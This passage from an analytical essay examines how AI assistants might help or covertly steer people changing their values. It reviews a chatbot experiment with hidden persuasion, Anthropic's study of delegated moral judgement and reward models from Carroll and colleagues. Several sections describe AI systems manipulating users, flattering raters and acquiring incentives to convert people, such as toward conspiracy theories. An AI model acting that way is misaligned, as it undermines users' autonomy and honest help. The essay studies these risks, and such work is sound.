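The design also makes it hard to say how much of the shift was persuasion. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people give them a second time. Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the neutral scenarios into high and low ratings. Just after the chat, only the ratings the chatbot had argued about had moved. But over the next two weeks the high ratings in the neutral condition fell as well, so the lasting effect is less certain than the immediate one. There was also no comparison group that had a balanced discussion of the same scenarios, and five minutes of careful thought might have made people more moderate without any steering.

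Participants found the two bots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that the participants didn't notice the influence. This is weak evidence, because you can notice that someone is trying to persuade you and still like them. The published ratings also don't include a direct question about whether the chatbot was trying to change anyone's mind.

The chatbot used mild methods. It asked about harm the person had overlooked or pressures on the wrongdoer, and it was instructed to be polite and avoid coercion. Because it gave people things to think about, its influence is hard to classify as manipulation under the bypassing account. It is easier to classify that way under the hidden-influence account, because the chatbot was given the role of a neutral coach and told never to reveal which way it was pushing. The chatbot was also careless in Klenk's sense,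 since it might tell one person that the manager's favouritism was worse than they thought and the next that it wasn't so bad, depending only on the number each had typed.

The results have limited bearing on the lawyer. The participants rated single cases, and shifting those ratings is not the same as changing what someone values. Their views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently, though the chatbot hadn't been targeting those. The participants also hadn't asked for help, and people who want to change may be easier to move because they are willing, or harder because they are paying attention. But the experiment does suggest that an assistant could noticeably shift someone's moral judgements in five minutes just by asking well-chosen questions.

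### People who hand over their moral judgement

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that some people asked for moral influence. They looked for "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users delegate moral judgements, or their understanding of their own values, to the AI, so that its values could displace theirs. A classifier graded each conversation as mild if the user occasionally asked for Claude's view on a moral question, moderate if they regularly asked Claude to say whether they were a good person, and severe if they told Claude that they trusted only its ethical guidance.

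Helping users work out what they already value doesn't count as distorting their values. The definition of actual distortion also excludes genuine moral learning, in which someone thinks over what the AI said and feels that the resulting view is their own, even if it is new. Correcting a factual error behind someone's moral view doesn't count either. On these definitions, an assistant could help the lawyer through a large change in her values without distorting them, but it would be a warning sign if she asked it to tell her what her values should be.

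According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for value judgment distortion, 1 in 210 had moderate potential and 1 in 70 had mild potential. In these cases, Claude most often judged someone in the user's life, for instance by calling a partner toxic or manipulative. Users nearly always asked for these judgments, with questions like "am I wrong?", and rarely disputed them.

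About 80% of the ratings users gave Claude conversations over roughly the previous year were thumbs-up. The share was higher when a conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion, and lower when users showed regret about a judgement or action they had taken from Claude. Users who had adopted false beliefs, mostly without realising it, still gave high ratings. A company that trained an assistant on ratings like these could end up rewarding it for telling people what to value.

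Regret also has a drawback as a test, because influence that worked completely would produce no regret. Sharma and colleagues counted a distortion of values as having happened only if the user later disowned the new value and blamed the AI for it. They found no such cases in the main sample but caution that this doesn't mean there were none. Elsa loves jazz and would happily say that she decided to, which is the kind of remark their guidelines list as a sign of healthy development.

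The rates are rough. They measure only the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone valued beforehand or did next. The classifier agreed exactly with a human labeller on 74% of 350 test ratings, and came within one grade on 96%. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could miss a change like the lawyer's, which might take fifty harmless conversations over a year.

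### Signs that help has become steering

People can be content with influence that has gone wrong, so how the assistant is helping is a better guide than how satisfied they are. One sign of trouble is that the assistant couldn't explain what it was doing without spoiling the effect. It could easily tell the lawyer, "I asked about the school concert because you told me you were sorry to miss the last one," but it couldn't so easily say, "I bring up your father's heart attack whenever you mention promotion, because it frightens you."

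Another sign is that the assistant stops presenting the other side. In the first month it may have told her about a partner who loves her work, and by the sixth it only mentions burnout. She can test this by asking for the best case for staying ambitious and showing the answer to an ambitious colleague. If the colleague doesn't recognise their own view in it, the assistant has probably been giving her a slanted picture.

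The assistant can also start aiming for more than the one change she asked for, as when it keeps suggesting that she leave the law and move to the country. Those may be good ideas, but they need a separate conversation.

Suppose a user asked for help caring less about her work and later says she misses it. If the assistant calls this a relapse, it is using her original request to dismiss what she thinks now. It can show her the reasons she wrote down earlier if she asked it to, as long as she decides whether they still hold.

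Finally, she may go from asking "help me care less about status" to asking "what should I care about?", and stop discussing it with her husband. She would then be relying on the assistant for the judgement she needs to notice a problem with the assistant.

None of these signs is conclusive, because someone who has changed for good reasons may also lose interest in the other side and stop talking about it. She would learn more from a month without the assistant's help, because she would spend it with people who want different things for her and could find out whether she still holds her new values when they argue with her. If the values last, that proves little by itself, since the participants in Hong Kong hadn't returned to their old ratings after two weeks either.

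## What an assistant does when its target is a fixed set of preferences

An assistant will avoid steering people only if its training gave it some reason to. Developers usually train AI systems to maximize a score, and usually calculate that score as if a person's preferences never change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* calls this fixed-preference assumption the stationarity assumption. Someone who asks for help changing a value intends to make the assumption false, so such requests are a good test of what these systems would do.

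### One reward function for a whole person

Reward learning starts from choices. A developer shows people pairs of replies, records which ones they pick, and looks for the scores that make those picks most likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that the most common formula for this is the Boltzmann model:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, and E[U(c)] is the utility they can expect from it. β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. If β is 1 and someone picks one reply over another 73% of the time, then according to the formula the first reply's expected utility is about 1 point higher.

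The formula ignores when a choice was made. Suppose the man who prizes wealth, and asks for help to prize it less, has to choose between advice that would earn him more and advice that would free his evenings. In January he picks the advice that would earn him more nine times out of ten, which puts money 2.2 points ahead. By December he has changed and picks it one time in ten, which puts money 2.2 points behind. If a developer fits one function to equal numbers of choices from both months, the difference is zero. That would mean he had no preference between money and free evenings, when he had a strong preference in both months.

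The formula can explain his change of mind only by assuming that he chooses unreliably. *Moral Change or Noise?* mentions training methods that withstand noisy feedback, but if a developer treated his December choices as noise, these methods would help the AI ignore the values he had worked to acquire. His behaviour alone can't show whether his values changed or he chose unreliably. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof that nobody can learn both what a person wants and how rational they are from watching them unless they first make some normative assumptions.

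### A model in which the person can change

The standard model of an AI that acts step by step is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to another, and one reward function. The AI looks for a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy earns the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

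- S is the set of states of the outside world, such as the man's job and savings, and sₜ is the state at step t.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" he could be in. Each one, written θ, includes everything that affects how he evaluates things, such as his preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI, and aₜ is the action it takes at step t.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of each possible next state of the world and of the man, given the present ones and the AI's action.
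- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the reward that he would assign to that step if he were in cognitive state θ.

In a DR-MDP, the AI's actions can change the man's values as well as his circumstances, and he may judge the same action differently depending on which values he holds. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every set of values he could come to hold. The case of a smoker who wants to quit, and would still be glad of it afterwards, may not be ambiguous. The man's request is ambiguous if he would regret the change by his present values but welcome it by his later ones.

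To say what the AI should do in an ambiguous case, a designer has to choose a utility function U(ξ), which scores a whole trajectory ξ, the full sequence of states, selves and actions. Choosing U largely means choosing which selves' ratings count.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer can't avoid this choice by treating the man's values as one more fact about the world, like his bank balance, and letting a single reward function respond to them. In their view, this either lets each self judge its own moment, which is one choice among many, or leaves the matter open. They also prove that once a designer has chosen U, an ordinary Markov decision process with one reward function can reproduce it, provided that the state includes the full history. Using a single reward function therefore isn't a mistake in itself, but developers who assume fixed preferences risk choosing a U without realising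 it.

### Eight objectives and a reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing, and one of their test cases is Derek, adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and rate it −10 per step.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Similar training practice | What the AI does with Derek |
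|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the self he is then | Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The self he ends up as, for every step | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The self he starts as, for every step | Learning a reward model first, then training on long conversations | Encourages him |
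| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have been without the AI | Some research proposals | Encourages him |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the AI may not alter how he would have changed | None | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The self he is now, for the next step only | Most recommender systems, and human feedback on single replies | Encourages him |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks | Methods that correct for people's biases | Encourages him if the designer picks the ambitious Derek, and otherwise leaves him alone |
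| ParetoUD | Every self he could become, each with a veto | None | Leaves him alone |

Real-time reward is the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) from t = 0 to t = H − 1. Initial reward uses θ₀ in place of θₜ at every step, and final reward uses θ_H.

Initial reward leads the AI to make Derek a poet and keep him one, because it uses his initial, ambitious preferences to judge all the years that his later self has to live through. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, since without the AI he would have stayed ambitious. Final reward leads to a stranger plan, in which the AI encourages him until the last step and then stops, so that he becomes ambitious again and looks back on all that poetry with approval.

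The matches with real training are loose. Carroll and colleagues have to assume, among other things, that the AI can tell from the context what cognitive state someone is in, and that people in the same state would change in the same way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback appears twice in the table because its classification depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, the rater judges a reply after reading all of it, which resembles final reward. If each reply is a step, training optimizes only the next reply, which resembles myopic reward. The rater is also often someone other than the assistant's user. When the assumptions fail, the learned reward is a mixture of many people's past selves, which amounts to privileged reward, except that nobody chose which self to privilege.

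### Incentives to influence, and lock-in

Carroll and colleagues say that an AI influences someone if that person's reward function develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person. By this definition, any help that changed the man's values would count as influence, however much he welcomed it.

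Real-time reward gives a good result for Derek but a bad one for Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates each step of being shown them at −100 and each step without them at 10. Once he believed them, he would rate each step of being shown them at 100. Over three steps, converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone scores 30. The AI therefore converts him, even though Bob would initially hate the idea.

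Their Theorem 1 shows that this result doesn't depend on Bob's particular numbers. Suppose a person has two possible selves, in a setting with finitely many states and no chance events, and the AI can turn the first self into the second but nothing can turn them back. Suppose also that the second self could get a higher long-run average reward per step than the first self could ever get if the AI left them as they were. Then, over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will convert the person. The first self's objections, however strong, lower the score for only a limited number of steps, while the second self's higher ratings keep adding to it.

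Real-time reward can even favour influence that both the original and the influenced self oppose. In another of their examples, a person at first rates a step without influence at 5 and a step with it at 0. Once influenced, they rate the same steps at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer no influence, by 5 points a step. But over four steps, the highest-scoring plan is to influence the person three times and then stop. This scores 0 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 65, compared with 20 for doing nothing, because the influenced self rates both kinds of step higher.

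Shortening the planning horizon removes some of these incentives and creates others. A system that optimises only one step ahead may serve clickbait, because it doesn't account for the user's later disappointment. It can also be hard to tell how long a system's planning horizon is. A recommender can come to plan over a whole session if it picks each video to maximise its forecast of the session's length and its developers keep retraining the forecast on the results.

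The final reward objective gives the AI even more freedom to influence people, because it does not depend on what the person thought at the start. With this objective, one step is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why assistants flatter people, since raters will score a reply highly if it has won them over.

An assistant that optimizes for a person's initial preferences locks those preferences in. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him more of them, and if he recovers, it will try to convert him back. Retraining on fresh feedback may not help, because Bob would still ask for more of the same. In a milder example, a player in a cooking game enjoys delivering plates but would come to enjoy handling onions by doing it. A robot serving the player's initial preferences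 has a reason to block their way to the onions. Many people acquire values this way, by trying something and finding that they like it.

The remaining objectives restrict influence, but each has a drawback. Natural shifts reward scores everything by the values the person would have had without the AI. The AI gets no credit for helping them reach better values, and it can still push them into a change, as it does with Derek. Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence, even when everyone would welcome it. Myopic reward limits what the AI can plan, but an AI optimizing it also pushes Derek to change. Privileged reward works only if the designer picks the right self.

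ParetoUD, named after Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability", allows a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those policies, it selects one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. For example, if Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but all Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck would be worst, the AI may encourage either career. When the selves disagree more deeply, doing nothing may be the only policy allowed.

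### A request to care less about money

None of these objectives was designed with requests in mind. The following example is new, not from Carroll and colleagues, and its numbers are made up.

The man who prizes wealth asks his assistant to help him care less about it. The example covers four years in one-year steps. The AI chooses whether to help only once, at the start. If it doesn't help, he keeps his present job and values for all four years. If it does, he moves to a three-day week straight away, and his values change by the end of the first year. His present self rates the old life at 5 a year and the new life at 3. His changed self would rate them at 1 and 8.

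| Objective | Not helping | Helping | Does the AI help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 4 × 5 = 20 | 3 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 27 | Yes |
| Final reward | 20 | 4 × 8 = 32 | Yes |
| Initial reward | 20 | 4 × 3 = 12 | No |
| Natural shifts reward | 20 | 12 | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | 20 | Not allowed | No |
| Myopic reward | 5 | 3 | No |
| Privileged reward, present self | 20 | 12 | No |
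| Privileged reward, changed self | 4 × 1 = 4 | 32 | Yes |
| ParetoUD | Present self 20, changed self 4 | Present self 12, changed self 32 | No |

Natural shifts reward gives the same scores as initial reward because the man wouldn't have changed on his own. ParetoUD rules out the change because his present self scores it at 12 and staying the same at 20, even though his changed self would gain 28 points from it.

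The example also shows the logic of Theorem 1. His changed self can average 8 a year, compared with 5 for his present self. Over one year, real-time reward is higher if the assistant leaves him alone (5 versus 3), but over two years it is higher if the assistant helps (11 versus 10), and the gap grows every year after that.

An assistant that optimises initial, natural shifts or myopic reward would push Derek into a new life but refuse to help this man into one. This is because Derek rates the new life highly now and will hate it later, whereas this man rates it poorly now and will value it later. A designer who chose initial reward to respect what people want now would therefore get an assistant that encourages Derek towards misery and turns away someone who asked for help.

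### What the scores leave out

None of these calculations used his request. A neighbour with the same four ratings would therefore get the same scores, even if he had never wanted to care less about money and would be appalled if an AI tried to make him. A system trained on real-time reward would change both men, and one trained on initial reward would change neither. If the AI should help the man who asked and leave his neighbour alone, each of the eight objectives gives the wrong result for one of them.

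Carroll and colleagues find a similar problem when they compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would be glad of once she had more energy. They give Diana the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no objective that depends only on the numbers can distinguish the two cases. They accept that the model leaves out something relevant, but they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant and express it as rewards. At least one missing fact, whether the person asked for the change, would be easy to collect.

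Real assistants do respond to requests, because the man's message is part of the conversation and raters tend to prefer replies that do what the user asked. This probably makes a chat assistant more helpful to him than the table suggests. But it leaves the raters to decide how much his wish to change should count, and they may be thinking only about whether the reply looks helpful. They are also unlikely to know what he would give up or how his values would develop.

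### Giving the wish to change a value

The scores can include his wish to change. Let m be the value his present self puts on becoming the changed self, counted once, when the change happens. Under initial reward, helping then scores 12 + m and not helping scores 20, so the AI should help if m is more than 8. Natural shifts reward has the same threshold, and so does privileged reward if the designer picks his present self.

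When m is at least 8, ParetoUD now permits the AI to help too, and in fact requires it. Helping is then no worse for his present self, and it is better for his changed self, which already prefers the change by 32 to 4.

The neighbour's m would be negative. If the man's m is 10 and the neighbour's is −10, then under initial reward, helping the man change scores 22 and leaving him alone scores 20, while changing the neighbour scores 2 and leaving him alone scores 20. Under real-time reward, the assistant would also help the man and leave the neighbour alone, because changing scores 37 for the man and 17 for the neighbour, compared with 20 for leaving either alone. But it would change a neighbour whose m was −5, because 27 − 5 = 22 is more than 20, so his later contentment would outweigh his mild wish to stay as he is.

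Two of the objectives do not depend on m. Under constrained real-time reward, the assistant must not help the man change, even if he badly wants to. Final reward favours changing the neighbour even if he strongly objects, because it does not count the preferences of the self who objected.

Myopic reward favours helping when m is more than 2, because it counts all of m in the first year but only one year of the lower rating. Under initial reward, the threshold rises by 2 with every extra year, so over thirty years m would have to be more than 60. It seems odd that a man would have to want the change fifteen times as much with thirty years left as with two. This happens because the calculation treats his wish as a one-off, when he probably wants to be someone who cares less about money, and not just to have become one. If he values being that person at k points a year, initial reward favours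 helping when 3 + k is more than 5, so k has to be more than 2 however long he has left.

### What the model can express

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express second-order desires, which they call meta-preferences. A self can favour the AI's influence only by giving high ratings to the steps that involve it. They suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another, which might capture the legitimacy of influence and people's autonomy more clearly.

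If help might fail, the reward has to depend on the man's next cognitive state, θₜ₊₁, as well as on the AI's action. As the model stands, R_θ depends on what the AI does, so a designer could add m to the reward for the action "help". But the man would then get the full m even if his values stayed the same and he had not become the person he wanted to be. An AI trained on that reward would learn to offer help but would have little incentive to make it work. Carroll and colleagues note that including θₜ₊₁ in the reward would be easy if the state of the world held enough information to show his cognitive state.

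Even with that change, m is the same however the man comes to hold the new values. Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences from preferences about how one's preferences change. The man might set m at 12 if he changed by talking things over, and at −20 if the AI changed him by quietly altering what he reads. A designer would need a separate m for each method the AI could use, or a rule that excluded some methods before the scores were added up.

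A number does have one advantage over a rule of always granting requests. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A man whose m is 2 would quite like to be less attached to money, but the change would leave him 8 points worse off by his present standards. An assistant could reasonably ask him about that before helping.

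### Measuring the wish

Nobody knows how to measure m reliably, and the man's behaviour is a poor guide to it. He is asking for help because he doesn't live as he would like to, so an AI that inferred his wishes from his habits might conclude that he barely wants to change. Asking how much he would pay to change is no better, because he values money more than he wants to, and his answer would probably understate how much he wants to change.

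The assistant could instead ask him what he prefers, but his answer would depend on how it asks. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people express different preferences when they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. More people favour a medical treatment when doctors tell them how many patients survive than when doctors tell them how many die, though the odds are the same. He might similarly give a higher number when asked "How much would you like to stop worrying about money?" than when asked "How much would you like to stop caring whether you can pay for your children's education?"

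Kanwal and Tran report that people often value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, especially if they were unsure beforehand. If the man was unsure before he wrote to the assistant, sending the message may itself have raised his m. An assistant could ask him again a week later, but having already said he wants to change, he may feel he has to be consistent.

Adding m could also count one of his wishes twice. When he rated the new life at 3, he may already have allowed for how much he would like to be the sort of person who could enjoy it. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the weights Pettigrew gives to different selves, and suggest that Bob's present ratings may already reflect how much he cares about the believer he might become.

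Once people know how the numbers affect the result, they also have a reason to exaggerate. If the man learns that the AI will help when m is more than 8, he can say 9. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of this in which Bob's present self could block his conversion by making its objection larger. But if his present self may adjust its numbers to get its way, so may the believer he would become, and both would have a reason to keep raising them.

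The assistant only needs to know whether m is above the threshold. It could ask, "Judged by what matters to you today, you'd be a bit worse off in each of the next four years. Is becoming someone who minds less worth that to you?" A yes or no would be enough, and it would be easier for him to give honestly than a number.

But a developer shouldn't reward the assistant for getting a yes. If its score includes the value of m the man reports after they talk, it can raise that score by talking him into wanting to change. It could do the same with the neighbour, who might then ask for help he would never have wanted if the assistant had left him alone. Measuring m before the assistant discusses the change with either of them removes this incentive, but the developer must then rely on an answer given before the person had thought the change through.

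## Alignment targets that allow for changing values

Developers could start with a target that allows values to change, rather than patch one designed for unchanging values by adding the man's wish to change as one more number. An assistant might serve what he would want if he knew more and had thought for longer, or whatever he values at each moment. Developers could also limit how his values may develop while the assistant helps him.

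### What the person would want on reflection

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks a friend for box A, when the friend knows that the diamond is in box B. He argues that handing over box A wouldn't really help Fred, and uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better.

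An assistant could apply the same idea to one person, and it would often work well. If the man wants to care less about money only because he thinks he can never afford to retire, a better-informed version of him would ask for a retirement plan instead. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the proposal, adds that people can learn about themselves. Someone might believe they want to ban green shoes out of kindness, then see a printout of their emotions, notice their bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and change their mind.

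Arbital also has to distinguish moral progress from mere change. It suggests that a change counts as progress if it would follow from learning new facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. But suppose the man already sees his finances accurately, has heard the arguments on both sides and knows why he cares about money. If he came to value free evenings instead, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would call that genuine value change. His present and later selves would be equally well informed, so there would be two answers to what an informed version of him would want.

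Yudkowsky's phrase "the people we wished we were" applies to the man, because he wishes he cared less about money. In another of the essay's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anyone. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Similarly, the man's wish to change would count as part of his.

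But this brings back the problems with second-order desires. Huck Finn wished he were the sort of person who would turn Jim in. More facts and arguments might have corrected that wish, but only if Huck considered them while he still sympathized with Jim. If we first imagine him as the person he wished to be, the same facts might not change his mind. Arbital acknowledges that giving people more self-control "raises further questions about which parts of the self" should control the others.

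A fully informed version of the young man would have to know what monastic life is like, and finding out might change him. The philosopher David Sobel argued against theories of this kind that nobody can properly compare two lives without having led both, and that leading one first would affect how they experienced the other. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a blog post about the problem, Yudkowsky doubts that someone who has led a life is always the right judge of it. He says that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. He would prefer to judge his possible futures by his current values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he doesn't yet have.

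That seems right about heroin. For the young man, it means that his present revulsion at obedience decides the matter unless he also values becoming someone who could love obedience. An assistant would then have to find out how much he values that, the same measurement problem it had with the man and his money.

Arbital recommends that the AI leave a matter alone when people's extrapolated wishes about it disagree. For instance, it should stop everyone from being killed but needn't settle which pizza toppings they eat. Both versions of the man would want him to stay solvent and see his children, so an assistant could protect those things and let him decide how important money is. But he has asked for help with that question, so leaving it alone would mean refusing his request.

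Yudkowsky's advice for ordinary friendships is more useful to an assistant. He says people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because they do it badly and are too inclined to interfere. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. Yudkowsky says different precautions apply to a superintelligence, but an assistant knows the user mainly through what he types, so its position is closer to that of a friend. It can tell him, "I think the pension figures might change your mind," show him the figures and accept his answer.

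The essay also suggests giving a distant future self more power to warn than to direct, although it later treats this as optional. Under this rule, an assistant should tell the lawyer if it predicts that she will regret giving up the partnership, but it shouldn't start steering her towards a life she has never asked about, even if it predicts that she would love it.

### Following values as they change

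An assistant that served the man's current values would keep track of what he values as it changes, without needing to imagine an ideal version of him. It would have no particular reason to help him change, since he still prizes wealth today, but it would serve his new values if he acquired them. It would also have to distinguish a change in his values from a temporary mood, such as one caused by a bad night's sleep.

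*Moral Change or Noise?* shows how hard that can be. The researchers asked people to imagine that two patients needed a kidney and only one was available. Each patient had eight features, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how many violent crimes they had committed. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, spread over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, so the researchers could see how often people gave a different answer to the same question.

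Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to the repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were most consistent when one patient was ahead on seven of the eight features. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less.

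They then tested how well AI models could predict people's choices. A model trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were less stable than average on both measures than for the 147 who were more stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers, though that model was less accurate for everyone. The least stable group also became harder to predict over time. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for this group grew significantly with three of the four training sessions.

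Some of this loss is unavoidable, because nobody can reliably predict someone who answers the same question differently ten minutes apart. The growing errors are better evidence that something about these people was changing. But the study lasted only days and used hypothetical patients, so it provides little evidence about changes as deep as the one the man wants.

It does show that people's choices alone don't reveal their reasons. The more consistent participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired. An assistant should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but both would produce the same answers. The researchers conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. The man's case is easier because he has told the assistant which way he means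 to change and can say why.

### How a slow assistant holds someone back

An assistant that updates slowly will ignore most bad nights' sleep, but it will also go on treating the man as he used to be. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, modelled what happens if that outdated picture also influences the person. Their model uses these quantities:

- V is the person's values, and M is the assistant's model of them.
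- E is the set of values that would best fit the person's social environment.
- α, the "alignment strength", is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards M.
- λ is how quickly the assistant updates M to match V.
- w is how quickly the person moves towards E by learning on their own.

For one person, leaving out friends and chance, the values change at these rates:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

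change in M = λ(V − M)

To apply this to the man's request, let E be the values he has asked for, rather than the ones that suit his environment. Suppose his old values are at 0, the requested ones are at 1, α is 0.3 and w is 0.1. If M stays at 0, his values stop changing when the two pulls balance, at 0.3V = 0.1(1 − V). That gives V = 0.1/0.4, so his values move a quarter of the way to the ones he requested and stay there.

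If M updates, the assistant's pull weakens as it catches up with him, and he eventually arrives. How long he takes depends heavily on λ:

| What the assistant's model of him does | How far he gets | Steps to get 90% of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Has no influence on him (α = 0) | All the way | 23 |
| Stays at his old values (λ = 0) | A quarter of the way | Never |
| Updates slowly (λ = 0.1) | All the way | 101 |
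| Updates quickly (λ = 1) | All the way | 30 |
| Moves to the requested values at once and stays there | All the way | 6 |

The last row looks like the best way to help him, but it could stop him from fully changing back. Suppose he reaches the values he asked for, but misses his old life and starts moving back towards 0. If M stays at 1, he will stop at 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, with values he now rejects. An assistant can lean towards the values he asked for, but it has to keep checking whether he still wants them.

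An assistant that also chooses what he reads could hold him back further. In an extension of the model, part of what a person learns about the world comes through the assistant's picture of them. If half of what he learns comes through that picture and M stays at 0, he gets only an eighth of the way.

In their main simulations, Tomašev and colleagues modelled 1,000 people, each with an assistant and values represented by 60 numbers. Neighbours influenced each other's values, which also changed a little at random. When the environment drifted steadily, stronger alignment left people's values further from those that suited the environment. When the environment changed suddenly, people with strongly aligned assistants took longer to recover, especially if α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. They also kept using their assistants heavily because the assistants still matched their outdated values.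 Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

They also prove that, for one person in a steadily drifting environment, any increase in α makes the fit worse. With the man's numbers and a λ of 0.1, someone would stay 40 steps behind the environment, compared with 10 if the assistant had no influence. But if the environment changes once and then settles, the equations imply a long delay rather than a permanent trap, provided the assistant keeps updating.

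Much of this follows from the assumption that an assistant which serves someone's old values also pulls the person back towards them. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI changed people's minds, including one in which short conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20% for at least two months. But that AI was trying to change people's beliefs. An assistant that finds the man well-paid work because he used to want it may keep his values as they were, or it may just annoy him. The numbers chosen for α and λ are also assumptions, so the steps in the table can't be converted into months.

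The model also assumes that moving towards E is good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when a society is moving towards something harmful, such as weaker protection of human rights, and that attachment to older values could then protect people. Similarly, an assistant that kept treating the trader as someone who cared about hungry people might slow the loss of his sympathy, which would be good.

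One remedy they test is to weaken the assistant's pull while the person is adapting. If M doesn't also update faster, it stays near the old values and pulls the person back toward them once the pull returns to normal. Weakening the pull and updating M faster works better in the simulation, but the assistant has to know how far the person still has to go. In practice it would need indirect signs of this, though someone who has asked to change can tell it how they are getting on. Updating M very fast could also make it swing back and forth.

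### Setting limits on the path

Kanwal and Tran think AI systems will influence what people want whatever their designers intend, so designers should govern that influence. They build on the model by Carroll and colleagues in which a person's values can change, but find its strictest objective, ParetoUD, too likely to recommend doing nothing. Under their alternative, Constructive Alignment, the AI tries to improve a person's wellbeing over the whole course of their interaction while keeping within five constraints:

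- inner coherence, which limits conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values;
- reflective endorsement, which limits how dissatisfied the person may be, looking back at the end;
- bounded influence, which limits how far the AI may move the person's preferences from where they would otherwise have been;
- epistemic integrity, which forbids adding to factual errors that affect what the person wants;
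- empowerment under uncertainty, which favours keeping the person's options open when the AI is unsure what they want.

Several of these targets lead to sensible advice. Kanwal and Tran describe someone who works to support their family until the work undermines family life, and suggest revising the goal so that it serves the commitment again. That supports helping the lawyer. Epistemic integrity rules out inventing a study about divorce to persuade her. Keeping options open supports the young man's plan to join in stages, although it could count against final vows as long as the assistant remained unsure about him.

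Other constraints are easy to satisfy in bad ways. The trader could become more coherent by losing his sympathy, and he would probably endorse the result afterwards. Reflective endorsement relies on the preferences a person ends up with, so it has the same weakness as the final reward objective. None of the five constraints covers the people who go hungry. Kanwal and Tran discuss systems with many users as a harder problem for later work, but the people affected by the trader's positions may not be users.

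Bounded influence matters most for a requested change, and what counts as influence depends on the comparison the AI uses. If the comparison is with an assistant that does almost nothing, all the change the man asked for counts as influence. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor. If the comparison for the man is a good human coach who would have helped him just as much, none of the change counts as influence.

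The formula can also rule out a lasting change, however slowly it happens. Suppose the man would have stayed at 0 without help, but the assistant helps him move to 1 in ten equal monthly steps. Each month, the constraint adds his distance from where he would have been without help, so the total is 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1 = 5.5 by the tenth month. It then adds another 1 each month, although he has stopped changing, so a lasting change will exceed any fixed limit if the period is long enough. A second limit is meant to control the speed of change, but it applies to the same distance. If it were 0.5, he would have to stop halfway, however slowly he moved. To limit speed, a designer would need to compare his values each month with those of the month before.

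### Who sets the limits

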